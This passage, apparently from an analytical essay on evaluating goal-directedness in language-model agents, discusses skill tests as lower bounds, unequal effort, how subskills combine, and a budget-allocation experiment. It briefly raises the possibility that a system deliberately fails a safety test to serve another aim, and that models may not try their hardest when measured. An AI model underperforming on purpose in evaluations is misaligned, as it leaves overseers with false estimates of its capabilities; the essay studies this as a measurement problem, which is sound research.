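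In *AllocBench (2026)*, four leading models divided a budget well in an abstract game where they had to decide when a colour had come up often enough to be worth keeping. More than 70% of the time, they waited for evidence that it would come up again. They didn't do this when the same decision was about which software tools were worth writing for later use. Instead, they spent the budget on the task in front of them and rarely mentioned the budget until it had nearly run out. The models had the skill in some sense, much as a chess novice can find a checkmate when a teacher narrows the choice to two moves. But the results from the abstract game don't show whether the models could have used that skill in the tool-writing task.

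### The skill test is also a choice

All of these methods rely on skill tests, but an agent that does badly on a test may not have been trying. A score is therefore a lower bound on skill, and equals it only if the agent did its best. Arghal and colleagues note that a system might deliberately fail a safety test if failing served some other aim, but ordinary lack of effort is enough to make a score understate skill.

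Underestimating an agent's skill lowers the benchmark and so makes the agent look more goal-directed than it is. With blocks of 7, 8 and 9 cm, for example, the average tower exceeds a random one by 0.78 cm if the agent measures each block once, 0.90 cm if it measures twice and 0.97 cm if it measures four times. The table gives the agent's goal-directedness for each combination of effort in the skill test and effort in the tower task.

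| Readings in the skill test | One reading per block in the task | Two readings | Four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Two | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Four | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In the first column, the agent builds the same towers every time. Its score rises from 0.80 to 1.00 only because it tried less hard in the skill test, so by this measure an agent that never tries hard at anything looks fully goal-directed.

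A score above 1 reveals the mistake, because the agent has done something that the test implied it couldn't do. But the score exceeds 1 only when the agent tries harder in the task than in the test. Everitt and colleagues assume the opposite, that a short test demands less goal-directedness than a long task. They support this by observing that the models' scores were below 1, and that the length of the text in the longer tasks doesn't explain the shortfall. This is good evidence that the models tried harder in the tests than in the tasks, but it doesn't show that they tried their hardest in the tests.

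One of their other results suggests that some models didn't make a full effort when their skill was measured. They use the number of readings a model takes in the height test as a second measure of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models in much the same order as the main score. But the height test also supplies the estimate of skill. If the less persistent models took fewer readings there, they probably made larger errors, which would lower their benchmarks and raise their scores. The real differences between the models would then be larger than the reported ones.

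An experimenter can reduce the error by testing skill under several conditions, with different instructions and rewards, and using the best result. This can only raise the estimate towards the agent's true skill, except that the best of several noisy results may be too high by chance. A low goal-directedness score is then fairly strong evidence of unused skill, because a better test would lower the score further. But a high score is weak evidence of full effort, because the experimenter may not have found the conditions in which the agent performs best.

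### When the parts don't add up

A low score is strong evidence only if the agent can combine the skills it showed in the separate tests. If it can't, R_full is too high and the agent looks less goal-directed than it is. Suppose an agent measures each block four times, but in one run out of five it loses track of its readings and picks two blocks at random. On average, its towers are 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.78 cm taller than random ones, the same as for an agent that measures each block once. Both score 0.80, although the first was doing its best and the second was careless. Counting the readings would distinguish them, so the fall in measurements that Everitt and colleagues observed matters more than the scores.

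To predict from an agent's separate skills how often it will complete a whole task, an observer needs a theory of how those skills combine. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating any score as evidence of capability presupposes such a theory, and that evaluators should state theirs. They describe models from educational testing in which a question requires either all of several skills or any one of them. Suppose an agent succeeds at one part of a task 90% of the time and at another part 80% of the time, independently. It should complete the task 72% of the time if it needs both parts, and 98% of the time if either is enough. An agent that completes 72% of its tasks has therefore used all its skill under the first theory, but less than three quarters of it under the second.

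The same models include a slip probability, the chance that someone with all the required skills still gets a question wrong. An observer who assumes a slip probability of 10% will regard 90% success as full use of the agent's skill, while one who assumes no slips will conclude that the agent left a tenth of it unused. Jo and Wilson add that these models treat errors as random, whereas language models make systematic errors that depend on wording, settings and context. A language model's skill at a subtask may therefore change when the subtask is part of a larger task, even if its effort doesn't.

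An agent's errors can also do less harm than the observer assumes. The simulation by Everitt and colleagues draws a separate error for each block. Suppose instead that a model's errors vary from run to run, but in any one run it overestimates every block by the same amount. It would still rank the blocks correctly, so it could always build the best tower. The simulated agent would sometimes choose wrongly, so the benchmark would be too low.

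The most direct check is to give the agent the missing step and see whether its result improves. Wang and colleagues did this with three models at the 20% budget. They made each model try every problem once before using more of the budget on any of them. On programming problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, where the best division of the budget would have scored 4.90, and the other two models also improved. On abstract reasoning, Hy-3's score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. The improvements confirm that the models could solve more programming problems within the budget than they had. But the rule also supplied a plan that the models might not have thought of, so the experiment can't show whether they had been unable to make that plan or had not tried to.
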